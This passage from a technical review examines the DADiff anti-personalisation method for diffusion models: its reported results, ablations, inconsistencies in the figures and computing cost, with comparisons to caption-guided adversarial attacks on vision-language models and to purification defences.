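DADiff's lead over DisDiff nearly disappeared when the exploiter used LoRA. FDFR was 0.31 for DADiff, 0.28 for DisDiff and 0.00 for Anti-DreamBooth. ISM was 0.29, 0.32 and 0.53 respectively, compared with 0.58 without protection. DADiff's lead was somewhat larger with Textual Inversion, where its FDFR was 0.38 against DisDiff's 0.25 and its ISM was 0.05 against 0.10. Tang and colleagues concede that the effect on other training methods is "not sufficiently strong". The journal version omits these results.

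Scores under LoRA also vary widely between papers. Liu and colleagues, who developed DisDiff, measured an FDFR of 0.68 for Anti-DreamBooth and 0.73 for DisDiff, while Park and colleagues measured 0.05 for Anti-DreamBooth. LoRA settings, such as how many weights are trained and for how long, may affect the scores more than the choice between DADiff and DisDiff.

Ye and colleagues also tested the methods on artworks in 15 styles from the WikiArt collection. They measured only picture quality, because face metrics do not apply to paintings. With the prompt "an oil painting in sks style", DADiff had the highest FID (637, against 555 for Anti-DreamBooth), but SimAC had a slightly higher BRISQUE (55.7 against 53.6). With "asdf" as the identifier, DADiff led narrowly on both measures, with an FID of 577 against 566 and a BRISQUE of 19.5 against 18.7. Neither score measures whether the model has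 learned the artist's style. For that, Ye and colleagues offer sample pictures in a Baroque style, and report that DADiff removed the style while the other methods left it almost untouched.

### Results by model version

Most of DADiff's lead depends on which version of Stable Diffusion the exploiter uses. The next table gives average FDFRs for every combination of versions. Tang and colleagues describe these averages as covering both datasets and all five prompts. Each cell lists DADiff's score first and the best rival's second.

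| Protector's version | Exploiter uses 1.4 | Exploiter uses 1.5 | Exploiter uses 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.94, 0.48 | 0.86, 0.61 | 0.64, 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 0.93, 0.39 | 0.93, 0.62 | 0.81, 0.79 |
| 2.1 | 0.78, 0.46 | 0.63, 0.44 | 0.72, 0.70 |

DADiff leads by 0.19 to 0.54 when the exploiter uses either of the two older versions, but by only 0.02 to 0.05 when the exploiter uses version 2.1. The protector's version affects this lead much less.

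A result in the *SimAC* paper helps to explain this. Its perturbations, made on version 2.1 with a slightly larger budget, caused face detection to fail in 96.9% of CelebA-HQ portraits when the exploiter also used version 2.1. When the exploiter used version 1.4, the rate fell to 20.5%, even though it was 99.9% for the plain prompt. The portrait prompt on an old version is therefore especially hard to protect against. DADiff's success in that case is a real advantage, but that case also makes its rivals look weakest.

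On version 2.1, DADiff's rivals may even have done better than Tang and colleagues' reruns suggest. For VGGFace2, Tang and colleagues' scores, averaged over the plain and portrait prompts, are 0.19 for Anti-DreamBooth, 0.64 for DisDiff and 0.72 for DADiff. With the same prompts and pixel budget, and apparently the same version, Liu and colleagues' scores average 0.67 for Anti-DreamBooth and 0.86 for DisDiff. Le and colleagues' own results for Anti-DreamBooth average 0.70. By these higher figures, DADiff is about as good as Anti-DreamBooth and worse than DisDiff.

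The three teams used photos of different people from the same dataset, so their scores need not agree exactly. But one method's scores of 0.19 and 0.70 seem too far apart for the choice of people to explain. On version 1.5, by contrast, the rerun of Anti-DreamBooth closely matches Le and colleagues' score for the portrait prompt.

Some of the printed averages also don't match the individual scores. When photographs are both protected and exploited on version 1.5, the ten FDFRs for each method average 0.95 for DADiff, 0.70 for DisDiff, 0.55 for SimAC and 0.49 for Anti-DreamBooth, but Tang and colleagues print 0.93, 0.62, 0.26 and 0.37. Anti-DreamBooth's printed FID, 377.66, is exactly its average on VGGFace2 alone, so that row may leave out CelebA-HQ, where its protection was stronger. Some results for photographs protected on version 1.5 and exploited on version 2.1 also appear in two tables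 with different descriptions. One table describes them as an average over VGGFace2 and two prompts, the other as an average over both datasets and five prompts.

DADiff ranks first on version 1.5 with either set of averages. But the ablations use the printed average of 0.93 as their baseline, so small differences from it are not reliable.

### The effect of using 25 timesteps

With a single random timestep per pixel step, the complete DADiff method scores 0.32, below the 0.37 reported for Anti-DreamBooth, which also uses one timestep but lacks both attention losses and the adversarial embedding. The other metrics are similar: ISM is 0.19 for DADiff and 0.15 for Anti-DreamBooth, and FID is 373 and 378, respectively. Under these conditions, everything DADiff adds to the denoising loss, including the adversarial embedding, brings no measurable benefit.

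Ye and colleagues also tried other numbers of timesteps:

| Timesteps per pixel step | FDFR | ISM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 372.7 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 433.1 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 464.6 |
| 50 | 1.00 | – | 497.5 |

With 50 timesteps, the detector found no faces, so there was no identity score to compute. Ten timesteps were enough for most of the improvement in the face detection failure rate (FDFR).

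A likely reason is that PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so an uninformative timestep can undo the progress made at an informative one. DADiff sums 25 gradients before taking the sign, so the timesteps with large gradients determine the direction. SimAC avoids timesteps where the gradient is small, which serves the same purpose with less computation.

Using more timesteps also helps without any attention loss. With only the denoising loss, DADiff scores 0.59, presumably with all 25 timesteps, since the paper mentions no change. If so, this version is essentially Anti-DreamBooth with more timesteps, and it scores 0.22 higher than Anti-DreamBooth's printed average, or 0.10 higher than the average of Anti-DreamBooth's individual scores.

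The attention losses seem to help only with several timesteps. Adding them lowers FDFR from 0.37 to 0.32 with one timestep but raises it from 0.59 to 0.93 with 25. Perhaps their gradients are too erratic to follow at a single noise level. Tang and colleagues did not test each attention loss separately with one timestep, so one of them may help there while the other does harm.

The DADiff paper also does not test Anti-DreamBooth with 25 times as many pixel steps. That would use the same number of noisy images as DADiff but update the photograph after each one. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether combining timesteps in one step is better than running Anti-DreamBooth for longer.

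### What each loss contributes

The loss ablation averages over the same 32 people and five prompts. Only the cross-attention loss uses the adversarial embedding.

| Losses used | FDFR | ISM | SER-FIQ | BRISQUE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 34.21 | 430.10 |
| Both attention losses | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 28.36 | 355.61 |
| Denoising and self-attention | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 34.86 | 451.48 |
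| Denoising and cross-attention | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 33.90 | 449.65 |
| All three | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 40.59 | 464.56 |

The self-attention loss raises FDFR more than the cross-attention loss, which is the adversarial-prompt term, regardless of which is added first. Adding the self-attention loss raises FDFR by 0.22 without the cross-attention loss and by 0.27 with it. Adding the cross-attention loss raises FDFR by 0.07 without the self-attention loss and by 0.12 with it. If we average each loss's two gains, the self-attention loss accounts for about 0.25 of the total gain of 0.34, and the cross-attention loss for about 0.10.

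The same numbers make the adversarial prompt look more useful when we count the share of remaining faces it removes. With the denoising and self-attention losses, the detector still finds a face in 19% of pictures. Adding the cross-attention loss lowers this to 7%, a cut of almost two thirds. It also raises BRISQUE, which the self-attention loss hardly changed, by nearly six points. If the figures are reliable, a protector who already uses the other parts of DADiff would have good reason to add the cross-attention loss.

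Adding the cross-attention loss reduces the influence of self-attention and changes the direction of the update. DADiff normalises the combined attention gradient, so this gain does not come from giving attention more weight.

The gain is also evidence about how the first stage was implemented. Under the printed update formula, the cross-attention loss should weaken the attack. If the loss really strengthens it, the code probably takes much larger steps than the formula describes.

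A test of the attention weight makes the ablation harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues varied the weight of the combined attention gradient relative to the denoising gradient, which is 0.4 by default. FDFR was 0.918 at a weight of 0.1, 0.930 at 0.4 and 1.000 at 0.8. At a weight of zero, the method reduces to the denoising loss, which scored 0.59. Nearly all of the improvement at the default weight would therefore come from raising the weight from zero to 0.1.

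This jump is surprising because, at a weight of 0.1, attention can reverse the direction of a pixel's step only where the normalised attention gradient is more than ten times as large as the denoising gradient. A few influential pixels might explain the jump, or the run with only the denoising loss may have differed in some other way.

The FID scores do not fit Ye and colleagues' explanation either. They argue that a lower attention weight damages pixels more and therefore raises FID, which was 498 at a weight of 0.1, 465 at 0.4 and 457 at 0.8. FID should then have been highest with the denoising loss alone, where the attention weight is zero, but it was 430.

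### Adversarial, random and zero embeddings

In the journal version, Ye and colleagues test whether the target of the cross-attention loss has to be adversarial. They replace the adversarial embedding with random Gaussian noise of the same dimensions, with zeros, or with nothing. Removing the whole loss cannot show whether the target has to be adversarial, because some other target might have worked just as well.

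| Embedding | FDFR | ISM | SER-FIQ | BRISQUE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 34.21 | 430.10 |
| Random | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 35.05 | 422.35 |
| Zero | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 34.13 | 433.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 40.59 | 464.56 |

The adversarial embedding raises FDFR by 0.24 compared with the random embedding and by 0.32 compared with none. Ye and colleagues conclude that the adversarial embedding carries specific, useful information. Taken at face value, this result is the best evidence that adversarial effects carry over from prompt space to pixels.

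The first row is inconsistent with the earlier ablation. Removing only the adversarial embedding should leave the denoising and self-attention losses, which scored 0.81 there, but the score here is 0.61. The row's BRISQUE of 34.21 and FID of 430.10 are also identical to those of the version that used only the denoising loss, and two separate experiments would almost never match exactly on both. The row isn't a complete copy, though, because its three face metrics differ slightly from that version's.

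One explanation is that the row without an embedding also lacks the self-attention loss. The test would then measure the combined effect of both attention losses, and most of the 0.32 would come from the self-attention loss. Another is that Ye and colleagues ran the right experiment but copied two numbers from the wrong row. They would then have reported two conflicting scores, 0.61 and 0.81, for what should be the same method.

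"None" may also mean that the ordinary prompt was the target. The loss would then keep the photograph's cross-attention close to its clean state, which could explain the fall from 0.81 to 0.61. It wouldn't explain why the BRISQUE and FID scores match those of another experiment.

It is also unclear whether the runs with random and zero embeddings kept the self-attention loss, and this changes what the test shows. If they kept it, their results should be compared with the baseline of 0.81 and the adversarial result of 0.93. If they dropped it, the baseline is 0.59 and the adversarial result is 0.66, from the version with only the denoising and cross-attention losses.

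| Assumption about the controls | No cross-attention loss | Zero | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They kept self-attention | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| They dropped self-attention | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Under the first assumption, the choice of embedding matters greatly, because a random target makes the attack worse than having no target and an adversarial one makes it better. That is plausible, since with a random target half of the attention loss would pull the photograph towards a meaningless state. Under the second assumption, random noise does slightly better than the adversarial embedding in FDFR, so the first-stage optimisation achieves nothing by that measure. The adversarial embedding would still do better in ISM (0.09 against 0.13) and FID (450 against 422).

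The result for the zero embedding suggests that the run did not include self-attention. Under the attention formula, an embedding of zeros gives value vectors of zero and therefore an output of zero. Cosine similarity with a zero vector is undefined, and common software returns zero with no gradient. The cross-attention loss would then have no effect, so the run should score about 0.81 with self-attention and about 0.59 without it. It scored 0.63, and its BRISQUE and FID are also close to those of the denoising loss alone. This evidence is not conclusive, because Stable Diffusion's attention layers add a constant to their output after this calculation. If the code reads the output after that point, the zero embedding still provides a target, which is the same for every position in the image.

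Even with the right losses, random Gaussian noise would be a weak control. DADiff starts from the embedding of a real prompt and moves away from it, so noise differs from the adversarial embedding in more than the direction of the change. Without that starting point, noise may push the denoiser into a state that no photograph could reproduce. A stricter control would move the embedding of "a photo of sks person" the same distance as DADiff does, but in a random direction. A second control, using the embedding of an unrelated sentence, would test whether any different prompt is enough.

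A fitted embedding would be another useful control. If it worked as well as an adversarial embedding, the benefit would come from adapting the prompt to the photograph rather than from making the model fail. Neither version of the paper includes this control or a comparison with *Anti-Diffusion* or the PAP method of Wan and colleagues, even though both methods use fitted embeddings and aim to protect against unknown prompts.

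### Computing time

DADiff takes far longer than its rivals. On an NVIDIA A800 graphics card, Ye and colleagues measured these average times for one photograph:

| Method | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 155.5 |
| DisDiff | 172.3 |
| SimAC | 174.5 |
| DADiff | 2,328.3 |

At that speed, protecting an album of 20 photographs takes about 13 hours with DADiff and 52 minutes with Anti-DreamBooth. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that DADiff's slowness limits its practical value, and describe their work as exploring how effective protection can become. MetaCloak is also slow. Park and colleagues measured 1,667 seconds for it and 92 for Anti-DreamBooth on a different graphics card.

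Ye and colleagues attribute the running time to the adversarial embedding and the attention losses, but the number of timesteps probably matters more. They report that 50 timesteps take about twice as long as 25, so most of the running time must depend on the number of timesteps. Finding the adversarial embedding in the first stage takes only 500 noise predictions, while the second stage processes 7,500 noisy versions of a photograph, so the embedding accounts for a small part of the time. Using ten timesteps would lower FDFR only from 0.93 to 0.90 and, if the running time is roughly proportional to the number of timesteps, would take about a quarter of an hour per photograph.

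### Sampling error and replication

Neither version of the paper reports error bars, repeated runs with different random seeds, or the number of pictures the exploiter's model generated for each prompt. That number seems to have been small, because all 20 of the separate FDFRs for unprotected photographs and for AdvDM are multiples of one thirtieth, after rounding. Many averages over hundreds of pictures would fall between those values. The most natural explanation is that each score is based on thirty pictures.

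With 30 independent pictures, an FDFR near 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.18. The difference between 0.91 and 0.22 on the portrait prompt is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 0.31 and 0.28 with LoRA could be due to chance.

The ablations average over more pictures but only 32 people, and protection may succeed or fail for most pictures of the same person together. The two estimates of the adversarial-prompt term's contribution are gains of 0.12 and 0.07. A gain of 0.12 is equivalent to faces disappearing from every picture of about four people, and a gain of 0.07 to the same for about two. Results for each person would show whether the gain is spread across the group or comes from a few individuals.

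The only published measurements of DADiff's adversarial embedding appear to come from the group that developed it. Ye, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, compared eight protection methods on portraits and artworks, including SimAC and Anti-DreamBooth, but not DADiff. *DLADiff*, published eight months after DADiff, compares its method with Mist, Anti-DreamBooth, DisDiff and Anti-Diffusion, but not with DADiff. Park and colleagues tested nine existing methods in November 2026 and also left DADiff out.

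## Other ways of carrying a text perturbation into an image

Other methods besides DADiff use altered text to shape an adversarial image. Since 2022, attacks on models that match pictures with captions have used altered captions to direct pixel perturbations, and several research groups have measured the results. Others optimise a prompt embedding, which the generator then turns into a picture. None of these methods protects photographs, but they show whether a text perturbation can strengthen an image attack under easier conditions than DADiff's.

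### Co-Attack

A matching model such as CLIP has an image encoder $\psi$ and a text encoder $\tau$. Training brings their outputs close together when a caption fits a picture, so the cosine similarity between the outputs measures how well the caption fits the picture. The matching models ALBEF and TCL add a third network that reads both outputs together. The usual test is retrieval, in which the model has to find the right caption for a picture among thousands, or the right picture for a caption. An attack succeeds when the model's top result is wrong.

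Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, noticed that separate attacks on the picture and the caption can work against each other. In one of their examples, a perturbed picture fooled ALBEF when it came with the original caption, but not when it came with an altered one. Their method, Co-Attack, coordinates the two attacks:

1. Replace one word of the caption $p$ with a plausible substitute, chosen so that the model's output moves as far as possible from the original. This gives the altered caption $p'$.
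2. Keep $p'$ fixed and perturb the picture with ten steps of PGD, within a budget of 2/255.

The text comes first because PGD can easily adapt the pixels to a fixed caption, whereas adapting a caption to fixed pixels requires a search. For CLIP, the second step solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(\psi(x+\delta),\,\psi(x)\big)+\alpha\,D\big(\psi(x+\delta),\,\tau(p')\big)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference, and $\alpha=3$. The first term moves the picture away from its own original embedding, and the second moves it away from the altered caption. DADiff's alignment loss works the other way round, pulling the perturbed picture towards a state that an adversarial embedding produced. For ALBEF and TCL, Co-Attack applies a similar loss to the output of the third network.

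An example with invented numbers shows what the second term can do. Suppose the embeddings are directions in a plane, and the picture and caption start out pointing the same way. Replacing a word turns the caption by 40°, and the pixel budget lets the attacker turn the picture by 40° in either direction.

| Picture turned by | Similarity to altered caption | Similarity to original caption |
|---|---|---|
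| 0° | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 40°, same way as the caption | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 40°, opposite way | 0.17 | 0.77 |

An independent image attack may shift the picture in any direction. If the picture happens to shift the same way as the altered caption, the two match perfectly again and the attack fails. The second term of Co-Attack's loss pushes the picture the opposite way. The picture's similarity to the original caption, shown in the last column, is 0.77 whether it shifts with the altered caption or against it. Only that column matters for image protection, because an exploiter never sees the altered caption. A better score for a perturbed picture paired with a perturbed caption may therefore reflect coordination between the two changes rather than a stronger image perturbation.

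### Results for perturbed pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested the second term by varying $\alpha$ from 0 to 5. At zero, the CLIP version attacks the image without reference to the caption. The attack was stronger at every positive value than at zero, and values from 1 to 5 worked about equally well. The test perturbed both inputs, so it doesn't separate the effect of coordination from that of carry-over.

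The next table gives the share of image-to-text searches that each attack spoiled when the attacker had full access to the model.

| Model and dataset | Independent attacks on both inputs | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30K | 64.0% | 73.8% |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| ALBEF, Flickr30K | 65.7% | 70.6% |
| ALBEF, MS-COCO | 60.5% | 58.8% |

The last row is an exception to the paper's claim that Co-Attack outperforms every baseline. The clearest evidence of interference comes from visual entailment, where the model decides whether a sentence follows from a picture. On ALBEF, an attack on the picture alone succeeded in 77.3% of cases, independent attacks on both inputs in 70.6% and Co-Attack in 79.3%. Most of Co-Attack's 8.7-point advantage over independent attacks came from avoiding the harm done by an uncoordinated word change, since it beat the image-only attack by two points.

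Coordinating the text and image perturbations doesn't reliably help when the attacker has no access to the target model. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, computed perturbations on ALBEF and tried them on other models. Co-Attack spoiled 15.2% of searches on TCL and 23.6% on CLIP, while independent attacks spoiled 17.6% and 31.2%. Much of the difference on CLIP comes from the altered captions, which on their own succeeded 21.0% of the time for Co-Attack and 29.3% for the independent attack.

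### Moving away from several captions

Lu and colleagues found a reason for the poor transfer. Co-Attack pushes each Flickr30K picture away from only one of its five captions. Of the attacked pictures that no longer matched any of their captions on ALBEF, about half (50.5%) matched one of the other captions again on TCL. This resembles the problem of cross-prompt transfer in image protection.

Their Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) uses all the captions and works in three steps:

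1. Replace one word in each caption $p_i$ so that the caption moves as far as possible from the original picture.
2. Perturb the picture so that it moves away from all the altered captions at once. To stop the perturbation from depending on one image size, add random noise and compute the loss at five sizes, from half to one and a half times the original.
3. Replace a word in the original caption again, this time moving it away from the perturbed picture.

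With $r_s$ for resizing the picture by a factor $s$, the second step solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_i\sum_s \cos\big(\tau(p_i'),\,\psi(r_s(x+\delta))\big)$$

SGA's success rate was 45.4% when transferred from ALBEF to TCL, about three times Co-Attack's. Only 28.9% of SGA's successful pictures matched another caption again on TCL.

In the ablations, using one caption instead of five lowered the success rate from 45.9% to 40.0%, while using two gave 45.5%. Using only the original image size lowered the rate to 34.0%, so varying the image size contributed about twice as much as varying the text. Averaging over several prompts did not help Anti-DreamBooth in Li and colleagues' test, but an exploiter usually trains with one caption, whereas a retrieval test can contain all five.

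The order of the steps hardly matters. Changing the picture, then the text, then the picture again gave 45.8%, compared with 45.4% for the normal order. Lu and colleagues conclude that the attack benefits from guidance between text and image rather than from a particular order. However, both versions use altered captions to make the final picture, so this test doesn't show what would happen without them.

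### The same pictures with ordinary captions

Lu and colleagues also report results more relevant to image protection, where they perturb the pictures and leave the captions unaltered. The table shows image-to-text success rates for perturbations computed on a version of CLIP with a vision transformer as its image encoder.

| Image attack | Same CLIP model | CLIP with a convolutional encoder | ALBEF | TCL |
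|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without captions | 70.9% | 5.4% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Co-Attack | 87.7% | 7.7% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| SGA | 94.1% | 11.2% | 3.9% | 6.4% |

On the model used to compute the perturbation, Co-Attack's image was almost 17 percentage points more effective than one made without captions. The captions were unaltered in this test, so the gain cannot come from coordinating changes to the image and text. On the other models, the gain was at most 2.3 points. SGA did better, especially between the closely related ALBEF and TCL (21.2%, compared with 3.1% for plain PGD), but its resized images account for some of that.

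The table is good evidence that text can guide a pixel attack, but it doesn't show whether the text has to be adversarial. The altered caption differs from the original by one word, so moving the picture away from one also tends to move it away from the other. Neither paper reports a control that uses the original caption in the same loss. The description of the image-only test also leaves unclear whether the guiding captions were altered or original. The evidence for DADiff leaves the same question open.

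Image captioning provides a further check, because a captioning model receives only the picture. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on ALBEF, gave the perturbed pictures to another model, BLIP, and measured how closely its captions agreed with human ones. The CIDEr score, which measures this agreement, fell from 133.0 for clean pictures to 125.2 with Co-Attack, 115.5 with SGA and 104.6 with their own method. The perturbations therefore do damage even on a model that never receives the altered text. The comparison doesn't include an attack made without captions, so it can't show how much of the damage comes from using captions.

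### Newer attacks on matching models

Co-Attack and SGA are now far behind the best methods. Some successors changed how information passes from the text to the image. *VLATTACK* (2023) produces several altered captions and divides the remaining image perturbation steps equally among them. *Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision-Language Pre-training Models through Collaborative Multimodal Interaction* (2024) collects image gradients during the text attack and adds them to the gradient that perturbs the pixels, so the text stage contributes a direction for the perturbation as well as a caption.

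Others simplified the process. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) introduces SimVLA, a method that corrects one problem in each of the three stages of the text-image-text procedure. In *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026) leave out SGA's final word replacement because they found that it often undoes some of the earlier damage. In their ablation, restoring this step lowered the success rate from 74.7% to 64.9% with one image attack. With another, it raised the rate slightly, from 52.6% to 53.5%, contrary to the paper's claim that every component helps.

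Shen and colleagues call their method Reorienting Adversarial Optimization (RAO). It tries replacements at every position in the caption instead of only at the most important word, and scores them against the whole picture and five crops. The image attack moves the picture away from both the original and the altered captions, and towards altered captions of other pictures. It also combines gradients from earlier steps at random to find more search directions.

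The next table shows their comparison at a pixel budget of 2/255 and one replaced word. The figures are success rates averaged over both retrieval directions and the three models the attacker could not access. SA-AET uses intermediate versions of the adversarial picture to vary its perturbations, while SADCA and HQA-VLAttack also steer the picture towards content that doesn't match.

| Attack | Year | Computed on CLIP | Computed on ALBEF |
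|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack | 2022 | 23.3% | 28.0% |
| VLATTACK | 2023 | 26.1% | 43.3% |
| SGA | 2023 | 29.4% | 43.8% |
| SA-AET | 2025 | 31.1% | 51.3% |
| SimVLA | 2026 | 41.8% | 62.0% |
| SADCA | 2026 | 46.7% | 55.6% |
| HQA-VLAttack | 2026 | 47.8% | 65.0% |
| RAO | 2026 | 56.2% | 71.1% |

RAO spoils more than twice as many searches as Co-Attack. Its ablation suggests that little of this comes from passing information between text and image. With CLIP as the source and TCL as the target, the success rates were as follows:

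| Version of RAO | Image-to-text | Text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
| Image attack only | 13.9% | 18.7% |
| Text attack only | 20.1% | 40.4% |
| Both | 33.8% | 53.0% |

If the two attacks succeeded independently, together they would spoil 31.2% and 51.5% of searches. The full method exceeds these figures by only 2.6 and 1.5 points. This estimate is rough because some pictures are probably easy to attack in both ways, so the expected overlap would be larger and the true benefit of combining the attacks somewhat greater. Removing the whole text attack also takes away both the altered caption in the test and any guidance the attack gave to the picture.

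Again, varying the picture mattered more. Without the text attack, using only the current gradient lowered the image-to-text rate from 13.9% to 11.6%. Also leaving out the cropped, shifted and resized copies lowered it to 5.3%. In DADiff's ablations, most of the improvement similarly depends on using 25 timesteps for each pixel step.

A larger pixel budget can raise the success rate more than any of these refinements. Chen and colleagues ran SGA at 8/255, four times Lu and colleagues' budget, and its success rate from ALBEF to TCL was 89.7%, compared with 45.4% at the smaller budget. The scores for Chen and colleagues' own method, such as 74.9% from ALBEF to CLIP, are therefore not comparable with those in the table.

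### Why a denoiser is harder to guide

Text is easy to use as a guide with a matching model because the model maps pictures and captions into the same space. PGD can measure the similarity between the picture and the altered caption, then change the picture to reduce it. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) notes that retrieval in both directions depends directly on this shared representation. Moving the picture within that space therefore attacks retrieval directly.

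A denoiser has no shared space in which to compare text and images. The latent and the prompt embedding have different shapes and interact only in cross-attention, so an attack can't directly lower their similarity. DADiff has to compare attention outputs instead. Someone protecting a photograph could use CLIP's image encoder to push the photograph's embedding away from the caption's, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't contain that encoder, and its denoiser might still learn the face easily.

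The matching models also stay the same throughout the test, whereas customising a generator may remove the weakness found by perturbing the text. The success of caption-guided attacks makes DADiff's idea more plausible, but it does not replace a test on a fine-tuned generator.

### Generating a picture from an adversarial embedding

An attacker who is free to make a new picture can avoid the problem of imitation altogether. They optimise a prompt embedding and give it to the generator, which turns it into pixels. Let $G$ be the generator, $z_T$ its starting noise and $c$ the embedding, so that the picture is $x=G(z_T,c)$. A classifier looks at this picture, and its loss $\ell$ is high when it gives the wrong label. The chain rule tells the attacker how to change the embedding:

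$$\nabla_c\,\ell=\left(\frac{\partial G(z_T,c)}{\partial c}\right)^{\top}\nabla_x\,\ell$$

Backpropagation carries the classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels through every denoising step to the embedding. Each update to the embedding changes the image in a way that should raise the classifier's loss.

SD-NAE (2023) uses this mechanism to make images that still appear to show the object named in the prompt but are mislabeled by a classifier. It changes the embedding of the word for the object. Prompt2Perturb (2024) applies the same principle to breast ultrasound images. Unlike with SAGE, the generator should still draw the right object, and the classifier should make the error.

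Here the embedding produces the pixels, so if the optimisation succeeds, the adversarial effect carries over into the picture. DADiff has no such guarantee because its pixels have to imitate the embedding's effect, so a generated picture's success is not evidence that DADiff's imitation works.

### Starting from an existing picture

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, come closer to image protection, because their attack begins with a real picture. Their method, APA, allows the attacker to change either the starting noise or the prompt embedding, which makes it possible to compare the two. It works as follows:

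1. Train a small LoRA module on the picture with the ordinary denoising loss, so that Stable Diffusion 1.5 can reproduce it even when its inputs change slightly.
2. Use DDIM inversion to find starting noise that leads to the picture.
3. Generate the picture again, show it to a classifier and compute the classifier's loss.
4. Send the gradient back through the generator and change the noise or the embedding. Repeat from step 3 until ten rounds are complete.

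Training for likeness comes first because likeness and attack strength conflict. When Jiang and colleagues optimised the two together, giving likeness more weight weakened the attack.

The fourth step needs a lot of memory because the gradient depends on intermediate results from every denoising step. APA saves memory by storing only some of these results and recomputing the rest. A less demanding shortcut takes the gradient at the final latent and applies a scaled copy of it to the starting noise. This shortcut doesn't work for an embedding, because an embedding doesn't have the same shape as a latent.

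Jiang and colleagues used APA on 1,000 ImageNet pictures to attack a ResNet-50 classifier, then tested the altered pictures on nine other classifiers. A lower LPIPS means a closer copy of the original. SSIM measures structural similarity and is 1 for identical pictures.

| What APA changes | Errors, ResNet-50 | Errors, nine other classifiers | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original pictures) | 7.0% | 6.8% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
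| Starting noise | 99.7% | 88.0% | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Prompt embedding | 99.5% | 62.1% | 0.09 | 0.82 |

Both versions fooled ResNet-50 almost every time. On the other classifiers, changing the embedding was much less effective, though it did slightly better than ACA, an earlier attack on the starting noise (59.5%, with an LPIPS of 0.37). Jiang and colleagues explain that the latent corresponds directly to the image, while the prompt acts on it only through the denoiser's noise predictions.

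The embedding version also changed the pictures less, so the comparison doesn't show which route is more efficient. That would require letting both versions alter the picture by the same visible amount. Jiang and colleagues also didn't test the two together, which would show whether an adversarial embedding adds anything to a direct attack on the image. That combination would be the closest equivalent to DADiff's claim.

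Some of the effect may bypass the embedding. The full APA method also uses a gradient from the classifier to adjust each of the last ten noise predictions. Jiang and colleagues present the embedding version as a variant of the full method, so it probably includes the same adjustments. In the version that perturbs the starting noise and uses the shortcut requiring less computation, adding these adjustments raised errors on the other classifiers from 48.3% to 54.9%.

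### Whether such a picture could protect a photograph

SD-NAE generates new pictures, so there is no original to protect. APA starts from a photograph, and the photograph's owner could publish the regenerated version instead. This would be a different kind of protection, however, because APA does not limit how much each pixel changes. Regenerating the picture after the LoRA training, without any attack, already lowers SSIM from 1.00 to 0.85, and the adversarial embedding lowers it only to 0.82. Most of the structural change therefore comes from regenerating the photograph, which in a portrait could alter details of the face that the owner wants to keep.

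A low LPIPS score is also weak evidence that people would notice nothing. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) define an "unrestricted" adversarial example as a modified picture that a model labels wrongly, but that people label the same way as the original and do not rate as noticeably more modified than the original. This definition excludes pictures generated from scratch, since they have no original. In tests with 346 participants, three attacks that use diffusion models and three that change colours all failed to produce imperceptible images. Fazlija and colleagues warn that automatic measures predict people's judgements poorly.

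The objective would also have to change, because APA is designed to produce a picture that a classifier mislabels, and mislabelling doesn't prevent a generator from learning a face. A protector would need to replace the classifier's loss with one that measures how badly a customised model reproduces the person, then backpropagate it through both the surrogate that trains on the picture and the generator that makes it. The embedding would then shape the published pixels directly, without DADiff's intermediate target, but the owner would have to accept a regenerated photograph.

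## Whether the protection survives purification and newer models

In DADiff's main tests, the exploiter trains on the protected photographs as published and uses a version of Stable Diffusion between 1.4 and 2.1. A real exploiter could clean the photographs first or pick a newer model. Either might remove the protection, including whatever the adversarial embedding added. None of the studies below tests DADiff, but several test closely related methods.

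### Cleaning the photographs first

Purification means processing an image to remove an adversarial perturbation. Ordinary filters can partly do this. A bilateral filter averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour, which smooths fine noise but keeps edges. DiffPure adds random noise to the protected image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. The added noise obscures the perturbation, and the model fills in the lost detail from what it has learned about ordinary images. GrIDPure, a variant for larger pictures, works on overlapping patches and repeats the process many times with very little noise, which preserves more of the face.

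In *Fragile by Design*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on protected photographs under conditions that favoured the protector, who knew both the exploiter's model (Stable Diffusion 2.1) and the training prompt. The table gives FDFR and ISM for one person from VGGFace2, measured on 30 pictures made with the prompt "a dslr portrait of sks person". Without protection, FDFR was 0.13 and ISM was 0.44.

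| Protection | Not purified | Two filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.90, 0.19 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.41 |
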